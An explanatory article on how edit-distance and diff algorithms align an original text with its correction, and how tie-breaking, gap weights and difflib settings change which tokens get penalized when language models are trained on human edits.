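# Finding the changed words in an edited text: alignment algorithms, tokenization and the choice of which tokens to penalize

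## How two versions of a text are compared

A text comparison program takes the original and edited versions of a text, works out which words they share and which differ, and returns a list of changes. Programmers read such lists when they review revisions to source files. Speech researchers use related methods to score a machine's transcript against a person's, and one of the earliest of these methods came from biology, where it was used to compare proteins.

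The list of changes can also be used to train language models. If a model drafts a sentence for a medical report and a doctor corrects it, the two versions together carry more information than a low score for the whole draft. A trainer can lower the probability of the words the doctor removed, raise the probability of the words the doctor added, and leave the rest alone. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this idea in *Beyond Imitation*. They argued that existing methods train a model only on whether a response is good or bad, not on what makes it so. Their method compares each response with a revised version and gives every token a weight in the training loss. Tokens the revision added or substituted get a reward, tokens it deleted or replaced in the original get a penalty, and tokens kept from the original get a weight of zero.

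If the comparison marks a word that nobody objected to, training makes that word less likely along with the real mistakes, and no error message appears.

Two versions of a text can be compared by characters, words or tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that most English words form a single token, usually together with the space in front, while rarer words break into several pieces, which is why tokens are called subword tokens. Whole words are enough to show how the comparison works.

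An alignment pairs units of the original with units of the edited text, though some units on either side may stay unpaired. Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, drew alignments as lines between two strings, where no unit touches more than one line and no two lines cross. When an editor moves a phrase, its lines would cross those of the words it moved past, so an alignment cannot include both. Some later methods add the move, or shift, as a separate operation.

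The alignment determines the changed mask, a list with one entry per token of the original. An entry is 0 if the alignment pairs the token with an identical one, and 1 if it pairs the token with a different one or leaves it unpaired.

### Filling the table

The edit operations that turn one text into another are inserting a unit, deleting a unit, and substituting one unit for another. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest total cost of operations that turns one into the other. If each operation costs 1 and keeping a unit costs nothing, this is the Levenshtein distance, named after Vladimir Levenshtein. NIST, the American standards institute, dates his paper to 1965 in Russian and 1966 in English.

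Trying every possible sequence of edits would take far too long. The way around this is to solve the problem for the beginnings of the two texts first. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the edited text. Against an empty text the answer is obvious: D(i, 0) = i, because every word has to go, and D(0, j) = j, because every word has to come in. For the rest, D(i, j) is the smallest of three numbers:

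- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes word i of the original;
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts word j of the edited text;
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, which pairs the two words, with c = 0 if they are the same and c = 1 if they differ.

Wagner and Fischer's proof that three cases suffice uses the rule against crossing lines. If the last words of the two texts both have partners, they must be each other's partner, because any other pairing would make their lines cross. Otherwise, at least one of them has no partner and was therefore deleted or inserted.

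For example, a model might write "no evidence of fracture" and a doctor might edit it to "evidence suggests a fracture". The table used to compare the two versions has the original down the side and the edited text along the top.

| | (start) | evidence | suggests | a | fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **no** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **evidence** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
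| **of** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **fracture** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The cell where "evidence" meets "evidence" holds a 1. Because the two words match, it has the same value as the cell diagonally above it, which is the cost of deleting "no". The bottom right cell holds the distance between the full sentences, which is 3.

Each cell depends on only three neighbors, so the running time grows with the product of the two lengths. Comparing a 500-word note with its edited version takes about 250,000 cells, which a computer fills almost instantly. Masek and Paterson, in *Computing String Edit Distances*, sped up the method by dividing the table into small blocks and computing the possible blocks in advance, but the plain table is fast enough for texts of ordinary length.

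### Reading the changes back

The calculation so far gives only a number, so the program recovers the operations by working back from the bottom right corner. At each cell, it looks for a neighbor that the cell's number could have come from. This process, called the backtrace, takes at most as many steps as there are words in the two texts combined.

In the fracture table, the backtrace has only one possible first step, which pairs the two copies of "fracture" and leads to the cell for "of" and "a". That cell holds a 3, which can come from either substituting "a" for "of" or inserting "a". The substitution path then splits once more, so there are three alignments in total, each with three edits.

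| Alignment | no | evidence | of | fracture | Inserted | Changed mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | becomes "evidence" | becomes "suggests" | becomes "a" | kept | nothing | 1 1 1 0 |
| Second | deleted | kept | becomes "a" | kept | "suggests" | 1 0 1 0 |
| Third | deleted | kept | becomes "suggests" | kept | "a" | 1 0 1 0 |

The second and third alignments differ in which new word replaces "of", but both mark "no" and "of" in the original. The first also marks "evidence". Few readers would say that the doctor changed "evidence", since it appears in both versions and the mistake was in "no". But Levenshtein distance counts only edits, not the words kept, so three substitutions score the same as a deletion, an insertion and one substitution.

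The distance depends only on the two texts, but the changed mask also depends on how the code breaks ties.

Wagner and Fischer's backtrace tests for a deletion first, then for an insertion, and pairs two words only when both tests fail. On the fracture table, it takes the insertion at the fork and ends with the third alignment, which leaves "evidence" unmarked. The documentation of NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, gives a different order: substitute if possible, then skip a unit of the first text, then skip a unit of the second. That order follows the diagonal straight up and marks "no", "evidence" and "of". Both programs are correct and report a distance of 3, but a model would receive a penalty for "evidence" only if its trainer used the second one. The weights that Guo and colleagues define depend on whether a token "is deleted or substituted", which for "evidence" depends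 on the alignment the code picks.

Repeated words raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If an editor cuts "a very very small fracture" to "a very small fracture", the distance is 1, but either "very" could be the one deleted. Wagner and Fischer's order deletes the second, while a backtrace that tries to pair words first deletes the earlier one. The resulting text is the same, but the choice affects what a language model learns, because the model assigns each word a probability given the words before it. Penalizing the second "very" makes the word less likely after another "very", which is presumably what the editor intended, whereas penalizing the first makes it less likely after "a", where the editor kept it.

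Some uses of edit distance avoid this problem. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce a fixed line from a film and based the reward on the Levenshtein distance between the output and the line. As they point out, this kind of reward gives no information about individual tokens, so the choice of alignment does not matter.

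### How often ties occur, and ways to settle them

Even very short texts often have several alignments that tie for the fewest edits. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), a paper on software for checking automatic transcripts, gives the example of turning "string" into "align", which takes at least five edits and has ten alignments that achieve this minimum. The number of tied alignments can grow quickly with the length of the strings. The paper's readers want to know which letters a transcription model tends to misread, but those counts vary between tied alignments, even though the total number of edits is the same. Similarly, the tokens marked in a changed mask can depend on which of the tied alignments is used.

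Moe and Roald offer two remedies. One is to average over several optimal alignments, which their software can either draw at random or list in full. For the fracture sentence, averaging over all three would give "no" and "of" a full mark each and "evidence" a third of a mark. This is a smaller error than penalizing "evidence" fully, but the fraction is somewhat arbitrary. Two of the three alignments differ only in how they treat the new words, so averaging over the distinct masks would give "evidence" half a mark.

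The other remedy is to merge neighboring edits into one, which reduces the ten alignments of "string" and "align" to four. In the fracture sentence, merging resolves only some of the differences. The second and third alignments become identical, since both now delete "no" and replace "of" with "suggests a". The first becomes a single replacement of "no evidence of" with "evidence suggests a", so the alignments still disagree about whether "evidence" changed. Moe and Roald add that merging leaves counts for single tokens ill-defined, which is awkward for anyone who wants to mark each token.

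*A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger example, in which the sentence "some things are worth noting" is wrongly transcribed as "something worth nothing period". The edit distance is 5, and eleven alignments reach it. Five of them delete one word and substitute the other four, so they count every word of the sentence as wrong, including "worth", which the transcript got right. The other six keep "worth". The eleven alignments again produce only two masks, which differ only on "worth". According to the paper, RapidFuzz, a popular library that computes such alignments very fast, returns an arbitrary one of the alignments with the smallest distance.

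They also measured how much an alignment can improve. Their score compares the character edits needed between the two full texts with the total edits needed between the aligned pairs, plus a penalty for pairing words of unequal length. A score of 100% would mean that the alignment adds nothing to the edits the full texts need. On English recordings transcribed with the model Whisper, the RapidFuzz alignments scored 58.9%, and a word alignment that takes spelling into account scored 65.8%. The algorithm that Borgholt and colleagues propose, which works on characters and can match one word to part of another, scored 78.8%. In Turkish, where words are long and built from many parts, the three scores were 32.7%, 40.4% and 77.7%.

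These numbers need careful interpretation because Borgholt and colleagues had no human alignments to compare against and designed the measure themselves. The intermediate word alignment changes the costs as well as the handling of ties. It is also doubtful how much of the gain would carry over to corrected texts. Spelling helps match a misheard word to the right one because the two tend to be similar, but an editor's replacement need not resemble the original word, so spelling gives no real help in deciding whether "a" or "suggests" replaced "of".

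A tie-breaking rule can also be deliberate. In *Phonetically-Oriented Word Error Alignment for Speech Recognition Error Analysis in Speech Translation* (2019), Ruiz and Federico align syllables, and in their example a recognizer output "or" where the speaker said "all at". Of the three tied alignments, two stretch "or" across both words, while the sensible one substitutes "or" for "all" and deletes "at". Their program picks the sensible one because it chooses the alignment with the fewest gaps between the first and last boundaries of a word. A crude version of this rule, fewest gaps overall, would do badly on an edit like the fracture sentence, because the only alignment without gaps is made of three substitutions and penalizes "evidence".

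### Scores in place of costs

Instead of breaking ties afterwards, one can change the weights given to edits so that fewer ties arise. The method from biology is useful for this. In *A general method applicable to the search for similarities*, Needleman and Wunsch (1970) wanted to know whether two proteins had a common evolutionary origin, so they looked for what they called the maximum match. One definition of this is the largest number of amino acids in one protein that can be paired with those of the other, allowing for any gaps.

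The algorithm now called Needleman-Wunsch uses the same table, with scores instead of costs. A match scores higher than a mismatch or a gap, which is a unit in either text with no partner in the other. Mismatches and gaps usually have negative scores. Each cell takes the largest of its three candidates instead of the smallest, and the backtrace works as before.

The two ways of counting are closer than they look. Let an alignment of two texts with n and m words contain M matches, X mismatches and G gaps. A pair uses up two words and a gap one, so 2M + 2X + G = n + m. Let a match score a, a mismatch b and a gap g, for a total of aM + bX + gG. Replacing M with the help of the first equation turns the total into

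a(n + m)/2 − (a − b)X − (a/2 − g)G.

The first term is the same for every alignment of the two texts. The highest-scoring alignment is therefore the one with the lowest total penalty, where each substitution has a penalty of a − b and each gap has a penalty of a/2 − g. Only the ratio between these two penalties affects which alignment scores highest.

For the fracture sentence, the first alignment has three substitutions, and the other two each have one substitution and two gaps. If a substitution has a lower weight than a gap, the algorithm chooses the first alignment and marks "evidence". If it has a higher weight, the algorithm chooses one of the other two and leaves "evidence" unmarked. Levenshtein distance gives substitutions and gaps the same weight, so all three alignments tie.

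| Match, mismatch, gap | Cost of a substitution | Cost of a gap | Words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −1 (same as Levenshtein) | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 1.5 | no, of |
| 1, −1, −2 | 2 | 2.5 | no, evidence, of |
| 1, 0, 0 (counts matches only) | 1 | 0.5 | no, of |

The second row is a common textbook setting. Raising the gap penalty by one point, as in the third row, is enough to change whether "evidence" is marked as changed. The last row corresponds to Needleman and Wunsch's maximum match, which here consists of the two words "evidence" and "fracture". Jurafsky and Martin describe a variant, proposed by Levenshtein, in which a substitution counts as 2 and an insertion or deletion as 1, the same ratio as in the last row. This variant finds the longest common subsequence, which word diffs also use, and it keeps "evidence" as unchanged.

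A high penalty for gaps (insertions and deletions) generally forces the two texts to line up position by position. Suppose an editor changes "no evidence of fracture" to "evidence of fracture seen". Under Levenshtein distance, the best alignment deletes "no" and inserts "seen". Once the gap penalty is more than twice the substitution penalty, the best alignment pairs each word with the one in the same position, and all four words of the original count as changed. A low gap penalty keeps as many words matched as possible. When the penalty for a substitution exceeds that for two gaps, the program never uses substitutions, and each replacement becomes a deletion and an insertion. The changed mask may well stay the same, but the link between the old word and its replacement is lost.

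A gap can also have one penalty for opening and a smaller one for each further word. Biologists do this because a single long gap is often more plausible than several short ones. In an edited text, it makes the program more likely to treat a cut as one missing phrase rather than as scattered missing words. The penalty for a substitution can also depend on which two items are paired. Wagner and Fischer suggested a smaller penalty for typing errors between neighboring keys, and replacing "fracture" with "fractures" could likewise have a smaller penalty than replacing it with "pneumonia".

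None of this removes every tie. The two alignments that keep "evidence" still have the same score under every setting in the table, and "very very" is as ambiguous as before. Code built on Needleman-Wunsch therefore also needs an order of preference. *Breaking the Script Barrier* (2026), which aligns words in speech transcripts, uses the order match, insertion, deletion, substitution for cells whose three neighbors have equal scores. This is nearly the reverse of NLTK's order. If extended to ties between two neighbors, it would keep "evidence" even with Levenshtein's weights.

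### Omissions

Some corrections mark no words in the original as changed, regardless of the edit weights and the tie-breaking rule. Suppose the model wrote "evidence of fracture" and the doctor corrected it to "no evidence of fracture". The edit distance is 1, and the only alignment that achieves it inserts "no". All three original words match identical words in the correction, so the changed mask is 0 0 0. This is about as serious as a one-word error gets in a medical report, but the mask is the same as for a sentence the doctor approved.

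The weights of Guo and colleagues have the same gap. Their method rewards a token added in the revision, but the original has no corresponding token to penalize. The model still learns something from the missing "no" when training uses both rewards and penalties, but learns nothing from it when training only penalizes marked words.

If the mark for an omission goes on the next word, it penalizes a word the doctor kept. Here that word is "evidence", and a penalty on it at the start of the sentence makes every other opening more likely, "some" as well as "no". There is some reason to mark it, because a language model writes from left to right and the omission happened when it wrote "evidence" where "no" should have come. But if the missing words belong at the very end, there is no next word to mark.

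A text of n words has n + 1 gaps where something could be missing, counting the two ends. A second list can record these gaps, with a 1 wherever the editor inserted something. This list is useful for counting omissions, but training can't penalize a gap, because a gap is not a token and the model gives it no probability to lower. The position of a gap can also be uncertain. In the fracture example, the second alignment puts the missing word before "of", and the third puts it after.

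## Word diffs and translation models trained on them

Suppose a model writes "possible mild asthma" in a patient's history and the doctor changes it to "asthma since childhood". The doctor removed two qualifiers and kept the diagnosis, but an alignment based on Levenshtein distance marks all three of the model's words as changed. Replacing each word with the one in the same position takes three edits, while keeping "asthma" takes two deletions and two insertions. A good tie-breaking rule was enough to leave "evidence" unmarked in the fracture sentence, but it can't help here because the two alignments aren't tied. Penalizing all the marked words would make the model less likely to write a diagnosis that the doctor accepted.

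A word diff gives the result most readers would expect, because it has no substitutions. It keeps as many words as possible, in order, and reports the rest as deleted or inserted. For this edit it keeps "asthma", so the changed mask is 1 1 0.

### The longest common subsequence

A subsequence of a text is what remains after deleting some of its words and keeping the rest in order. The remaining words need not have been adjacent, so "evidence fracture" is a subsequence of both "no evidence of fracture" and "evidence suggests a fracture". The two texts share no subsequence of three or more words, so this is their longest common subsequence.

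Finding the longest common subsequence takes a table much like the one for edit distance. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the original and the first j words of the edited text. If word i and word j are the same, L(i, j) is L(i−1, j−1) + 1. If they differ, they can't be matched, so L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). A backtrace through the table then recovers the words in the subsequence.

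Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, gives the link between this length and the number of edits. If the texts have N and M words and share a subsequence of L words, the diff deletes N − L words and inserts M − L, so the number of edits is

D = N + M − 2L.

For the asthma edit, D is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Because N and M are fixed, keeping the most words is the same problem as making the fewest deletions and insertions.

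### Myers' algorithm

Filling in the full table is wasteful when the two texts are nearly identical, as a text and its corrected version usually are. Myers' algorithm explores only the part of the table near the best path. The original runs along the top of the table and the edited text down the side. A path starts at the top left corner, (0, 0), and must reach the bottom right corner, (N, M). A step to the right deletes a word of the original, and a step down inserts a word of the edited text. Where the next words of both texts match, the path can also take a diagonal step, which keeps the word and doesn't count as an edit.

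The algorithm numbers the diagonals of the grid by k = x − y and proceeds in rounds:

1. Start at (0, 0) and take free diagonal steps for as long as the words match.
2. Allow one more edit. For each diagonal within reach, look at the furthest points of the last round on the two neighboring diagonals. Step right from one or down from the other, whichever gets further.
3. From the new point, again take free steps for as long as the words match.
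4. Stop if a path has reached (N, M). Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The algorithm can keep only the furthest point on each diagonal, because a path that is further back on the same diagonal after the same number of edits cannot finish with fewer total edits than the path ahead of it.

For the asthma edit, the algorithm takes five rounds, including the one without edits. Each pair in the table gives the number of words used up in the original and the number used up in the edited text.

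| Edits allowed | Furthest points inside the grid |
|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2), (1, 1), (3, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 3), (1, 2), (3, 2) |
| 4 | (1, 3), (3, 3) |

The diff finds "asthma" at the point (3, 1) in the third row. Deleting "possible" and "mild" leads to (2, 0). The next word in both texts is then "asthma", so the free step leads to (3, 1). Inserting "since" and "childhood" completes the path. The program saves the furthest points of every round so that it can follow them back to the start and list the edits.

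If an editor replaces ten words of a 500-word note, D is 20. Myers' algorithm then takes at most 41 × 500, or about 20,000, of the free steps that dominate its running time, while the full table has 250,000 cells. The algorithm became the basis of a new version of the Unix program *diff*, which usually ran two to four times faster than the old version, although the old version was better for files with nothing in common.

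Word diffs can have ties too. If an editor changes "chronic mild asthma" to "mild chronic asthma", a diff can keep "asthma" and only one of the two adjectives. Myers' pseudocode keeps "mild" and marks "chronic". The editor probably objected only to the order of the two words.

### Taking the longest block first

Many Python programs compare texts with *difflib*, a module that comes with the language. Its central class, SequenceMatcher, looks for the longest unbroken run of items that occurs in both sequences, rather than their longest common subsequence. It then does the same with the parts to the left of that run and with the parts to the right, and repeats this until nothing matches. If several runs are equally long, it takes the one that starts earliest in the first sequence and, among those, the one that starts earliest in the second.

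On the asthma edit, *difflib* agrees with the word diff, because "asthma" is the only possible match. The two methods disagree when a long run of shared words is at opposite ends of the two texts. Suppose an editor changes "cough, fever and wheeze since childhood" to "since childhood, cough with fever but no wheeze". Leaving punctuation aside, the longest common subsequence is "cough fever wheeze", so a word diff marks "and", "since" and "childhood" in the original. The longest unbroken run is "since childhood", which *difflib* matches first. The rest of the original is to the left of that run and the rest of the edited text is to the right, so nothing else can match, and *difflib* marks the original's other four words, including all three symptoms.

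According to Python's documentation, the result is not minimal but is easier to read. A minimal diff matches words wherever it can, "sometimes at accidental matches 100 pages apart", whereas matching unbroken runs keeps the matches local. Readability is a good reason to accept a longer diff when a person will read it, but a weaker one when the marks are used directly in training, because the penalty applies to each marked word whether or not the diff looks natural.

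The order of the two texts can also matter. Python's documentation compares "tide" with "diet" letter by letter and gets a similarity of 0.25, but 0.5 with the words swapped. All the shared runs are one letter long, so SequenceMatcher starts with the earliest one in its first argument. If that argument is "tide", it pairs the "t", which is the last letter of "diet", so nothing is left to match "ide". If it is "diet", it pairs the "d" and then the "e". Passing the edited text first can therefore give a different changed mask from passing the original first.

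### Frequent words in long responses

By default, *difflib* also stops using very frequent items to find matches. If the second sequence has at least 200 items, it sets aside as "popular" any item whose repeats, not counting the first occurrence, make up more than 1% of the sequence. In a text of exactly 200 words, four occurrences are enough. Words such as "the", "of" and "and" easily pass that limit in ordinary prose, and "no" may well pass it in a medical note.

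Such a word can still count as kept if it stands next to another match, because the program extends each match to identical neighbors. A frequent word between two changes has no matching neighbor, so it can be marked as changed even when the editor kept it. Suppose an editor turns "has no wheeze" into "reports no wheezing". In a short note, *difflib* keeps "no" and the changed mask is 1 0 1. In a 200-word note where "no" occurs four times, *difflib* can't start a match at "no", and the mask becomes 1 1 1. Training then penalizes the model for "no", which carries much of the meaning.

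The rule also takes effect abruptly. Terry Reedy, a Python developer, showed this on a mailing list with strings made almost entirely of the letter "y". When the second string grew from 199 characters to 200, the similarity fell to 0.0, although the correct value was 0.995. Adding one word to the end of an edited response can likewise change the marks throughout it. Because the program counts frequencies only in the second sequence, swapping the texts can also change which words it sets aside.

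The problem is worse with smaller units, because a text reaches 200 subword tokens sooner than 200 words, and 200 characters within two or three sentences. When the units are characters, spaces and most common letters exceed the limit. In *difflib.SequenceMatcher not matching long sequences*, a report on Python's bug tracker, a user described a comparison that deleted a large part of a string and inserted almost the same text again. Turning the rule off solved the problem. Training marks computed with *difflib* should therefore be computed with *autojunk* set to False. The rule exists partly to save time, but a few extra seconds of computing do less harm than penalties on words that nobody changed.

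### Cleaning up accidental matches

The opposite mistake is to keep too much. In *Token‐based linear diff problems*, Hughes (2024) gives the example of an editor changing "foo(); bar();" to "if (true) { foo(); }". A person would say that the call to "foo" stayed, which means keeping four tokens ("foo", its two parentheses and the semicolon). But the longest common subsequence has five tokens, two pairs of parentheses and a semicolon, so a diff that keeps as many tokens as possible marks "foo" as new.

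In prose, short function words play the part of the brackets. If an editor changes "the lungs show signs of asthma" to "the patient has no history of wheezing", a word diff keeps "the" and "of". The second match is almost certainly an accident, and it splits one rewritten phrase into two edits. Many diff programs therefore run a clean-up pass after the comparison:

1. Find each kept run that has changes on both sides.
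2. Measure the change on each side, counting the deleted or the inserted text, whichever is longer.
3. If the kept run is no longer than either change, drop the match, so that its words count as deleted and inserted again.
4. Merge the neighboring deletions and insertions, and check again, since a merged change is longer and may swallow the next short match.

In the example, the single unchanged word "of" stands between a change of four words and a change of one, so the clean-up merges all three into one replacement of "lungs show signs of asthma". It keeps "The" as unchanged because nothing before it changed.

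Programs can also decide which matches to keep by penalizing each separate edit. The code in RhodeCode's *diff match patch* includes a setting that counts each separate edit as four edited characters, so a match that splits one edit into two has to be long enough to offset the extra edit. By default, the same code searches for a diff for at most one second, so the marks on a very long text could depend on how fast the computer is.

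Clean-up makes a diff easier to read, but it can undo what the word diff gained. In the asthma edit, the single word "asthma" sits between two changes of two words each. The rule that drops the match on "of" also drops the match on "asthma", and the mask goes back to 1 1 1. Measuring length in characters doesn't help, because the changes on both sides are still longer than "asthma". A fixed limit of four letters would drop "of" and keep "asthma", but it would also drop "no". A list of function words to drop might work better if it leaves out negations. Even then, it isn't obvious that a trainer should want "of" marked. It was the right word after "signs", and penalizing it there would make "signs in" and "signs for" more likely.

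### Training translation models on the marks

Translation is a natural place to try such marks because translators already correct machine output. A translation model usually learns by predicting each word of a human translation from the source sentence and the preceding words of that translation. With this method, known as teacher forcing, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during training and gets no signal about which of its own words were wrong.

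*Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2023) adds a second training objective. During training, the model translates each source sentence afresh. A token diff compares this output with the post-edit, a translation corrected by a person, and every output token without a match gets a negative weight, which lowers its probability. The usual objective still raises the probability of the post-edit, so the model can also learn from words its own translation left out.

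Comparing the post-edit with fresh output puts the penalties on words the model writes now, rather than on mistakes it has already stopped making. However, the editor may never have seen the sentence being compared. Suppose the first output contained "since childhood" and the editor left it alone. If the model later writes "from childhood", the diff marks "from", although nobody has judged it. As the model moves further from the output the editor corrected, more of the marks will reflect differences in wording rather than errors.

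Researchers could avoid the diff by asking people to mark the wrong words directly. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) tested this with junior professional translators, who both marked and corrected errors. Surprisingly, they agreed less about which words to mark than about which words to correct. One possible reason is that translators have to produce an acceptable sentence when they correct, but can mark a word without deciding what should replace it. Fine-tuning worked with either kind of data. The result gives no reason to expect direct marking to be more consistent than correction, though agreement does not prove that the marks were right.

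### Marking by absence

*QuickEdit* (Grangier and Auli, 2017) uses a much simpler rule that involves no alignment. It marks a word of the machine translation if that word does not occur anywhere in the reference translation, so there are no ties to break and no edit weights to set. The rule correctly marks "possible" and "mild" in the asthma edit, and only "no" and "of" in the fracture sentence.

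The rule fails where position or number matters. The following table compares it with Myers' algorithm and *difflib* on texts too short to trigger *difflib*'s rule about frequent items.

| Original | Edited text | Myers | difflib | Absent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible mild asthma | asthma since childhood | possible, mild | possible, mild | possible, mild |
| chronic mild asthma | mild chronic asthma | chronic | mild | none |
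| a very very small fracture | a very small fracture | second "very" | first "very" | none |
| cough fever and wheeze since childhood | since childhood cough with fever but no wheeze | and, since, childhood | cough, fever, and, wheeze | and |
| no fever but cough | fever but no cough | no | no | none |

The absence rule does better than either alignment in the fourth row, because the symptoms and "since childhood" all remain after the edit. In the last row it marks nothing, even though the edit reverses both findings. The rule is even weaker on long texts, because a common word is nearly certain to occur somewhere in the reference, so it goes unmarked. In long texts, *difflib* has the opposite problem and marks common words too readily.

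The simple rule was enough for Grangier and Auli because they used the marks to tell a translation system which words to avoid, not to assign penalties. Their system takes a source sentence and a draft translation with some words crossed out, and writes a new translation. It may not use a crossed-out word anywhere in the new sentence, so the word's position in the draft hardly matters. Marks from a word diff would suit this system badly, because crossing out one "very" would ban the other as well.

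They simulated the editor by crossing out every word the rule marked. As a baseline, they barred the original translation system from using the marked words. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap of word sequences between a translation and a reference. On a standard English-to-German test set, the first drafts scored 25.2, the baseline 30.7 and QuickEdit 36.6. From German into English, the scores were 29.7, 34.6 and 41.3.

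These gains overstate what a real editor would see. As Grangier and Auli point out, the simulated marks are based on the reference translation, so every crossed-out word is absent from the reference. A real editor also might not mark every such word. When they limited the simulated editor to one or two marks per sentence, QuickEdit had only a small advantage over the baseline. Both systems received the same list of marked words, so the comparison does show that a model can make good use of the marks beyond avoiding those words.

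### Weighting corrected segments in image descriptions

Models that describe images often mention things that aren't there. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) notes that such errors are often a small part of an otherwise accurate response. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct the false segments directly in responses to about 1,400 prompts. The corrected responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, more than any other type.

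Their training method is a variant of direct preference optimization, or DPO, which uses pairs of a better and a worse response. DPO raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. In the plain version, every token counts equally. Yu and colleagues instead score each response as

(1/N) × (sum of log p over unchanged tokens + γ × sum of log p over corrected tokens),

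where p is the probability of a token given the image, the prompt and the preceding tokens, and γ is 5. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which stops longer responses from getting higher scores. If each corrected segment were two words long, the corrected words would make up about 8% of an average response but carry about 31% of the weight.

RLHF-V's method section defines corrected segments by what the annotators changed and doesn't give an algorithm for finding them in the token sequence. With so few corrections in a short response, most alignments would probably mark most tokens the same way. A wrong mark also does less harm in RLHF-V, where it only makes an existing push on a token's probability five times stronger, than in the method of Berger and colleagues, where it determines whether a token gets a penalty at all. If an alignment wrongly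 marked "asthma" as corrected in both versions of the asthma edit, training would push harder against "asthma" after "possible mild", but also harder in its favor at the start of the sentence.

To see what effect the weights had, Yu and colleagues trained a version with plain DPO on the same corrections. The table gives the percentage of responses with errors. The first four result columns come from a test of 146 responses labeled by people, and the last comes from MMHal-Bench, a benchmark whose 96 prompts are also part of that test.

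| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| Questions about images only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 | 58.3 |
| The same, then plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 | 54.2 |
| The same, then weighted DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

The full method and plain DPO reduced object errors by the same amount, about a third. The weights lowered the overall rate by two percentage points, or three responses out of 146, and the rate on MMHal-Bench by two responses out of 96. They improved results on positions but worsened them on numbers. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, though Yu and colleagues take the overall difference as evidence for the weighting.

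The evidence for the corrections themselves is stronger. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with 2,200 human rankings of whole responses from another project, the model learned more slowly, needing roughly ten times as many rankings to reach the error rate it had reached with about 200 corrections. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing which words changed, because a correction also supplies a right answer and a ranking may not. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that correcting segments takes more annotation work than choosing between responses, which makes the method harder to apply to large and varied collections.

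*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme* (2025) computes token weights for DPO from any pair of responses, which avoids the expense of corrections. Much like an edit distance, it estimates the least effort needed to turn one response into the other, then uses the result to emphasize the more meaningful differences. This raised the length-adjusted win rate by up to 10.9% over plain DPO on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark that compares models' answers to instructions.

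## Translation edit rate and moved phrases

Edit distance and word diffs use alignments whose lines can't cross, so they can't represent a moved phrase. This matters for translation because correct translations of the same sentence often differ mostly in the order of their phrases, as *CDER* (Leusch, Ueffing and Ney, 2006) points out.

A translation model might write "on Monday the clinic will send the test results to your doctor", which an editor changes to "the clinic will send your doctor the test results on Monday". The editor dropped one word, "to", and rearranged the rest. The Levenshtein distance is nevertheless 7:

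- two deletions remove "on Monday" from the start;
- two insertions add "your doctor" after "send";
- one deletion and two substitutions turn "to your doctor" into "on Monday" at the end.

Each moved phrase counts twice, once at its old position and once at its new one. The alignment marks five of the 12 words in the original ("on", "Monday", "to", "your" and "doctor"). Dividing the 7 edits by the 11 words of the edited text gives 0.64, a figure one would expect from a heavy rewrite.

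If a phrase of k words moves past m other words and no word repeats, the Levenshtein distance is twice the smaller of k and m. The alignment keeps the longer stretch and deletes and reinserts the shorter one. The two texts don't show which stretch the editor moved, so the alignment can mark words that the editor left in place.

### Counting a move as one edit

*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) proposed a measure that counts shifts as well as insertions, deletions and substitutions. A shift moves a run of consecutive words and counts as one edit, regardless of the run's length or how far it moves. The paper calls this flat count "somewhat arbitrary". Translation edit rate (TER) is the total number of edits divided by the length of the reference translation. If there are several references, the program counts edits to the closest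 one and divides by the average length of all of them. The clinic sentence needs two shifts and one deletion, so its TER is 3/11, or 0.27.

A good translation can score badly against an independently written reference. Snover and colleagues give the example of a translation that begins "this week the Saudis denied" where the reference has "Saudi Arabia denied this week". The translation's only real fault is a missing "American" before "new york times", but its TER is 31%.

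Human-targeted TER, or HTER, measures TER against a corrected version of the machine's output. An annotator edits the output until it is fluent and has the same meaning as the references. HTER is closer than TER to training on corrections, because it compares a text with its own post-edit. The number of edits is still divided by the length of the independent references, since annotators could otherwise lower the score by writing long corrections.

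### Why programs approximate the minimum

Finding the smallest number of edits is easy when moves are not allowed. Shapira and Storer proved in *Edit Distance with Move Operations* that the problem with insertions, deletions and moves is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it stays fast on all inputs as they grow.

Their proof turns another NP-complete problem, bin packing, into a text comparison. In the version they use, the question is whether one can sort a list of numbers into a given number of bins so that each bin adds up to exactly the same total. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and two bins of size 3, the two texts are:

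- original: `$$#a#aa#aaa`
- edited: `aaa$aaa$###`

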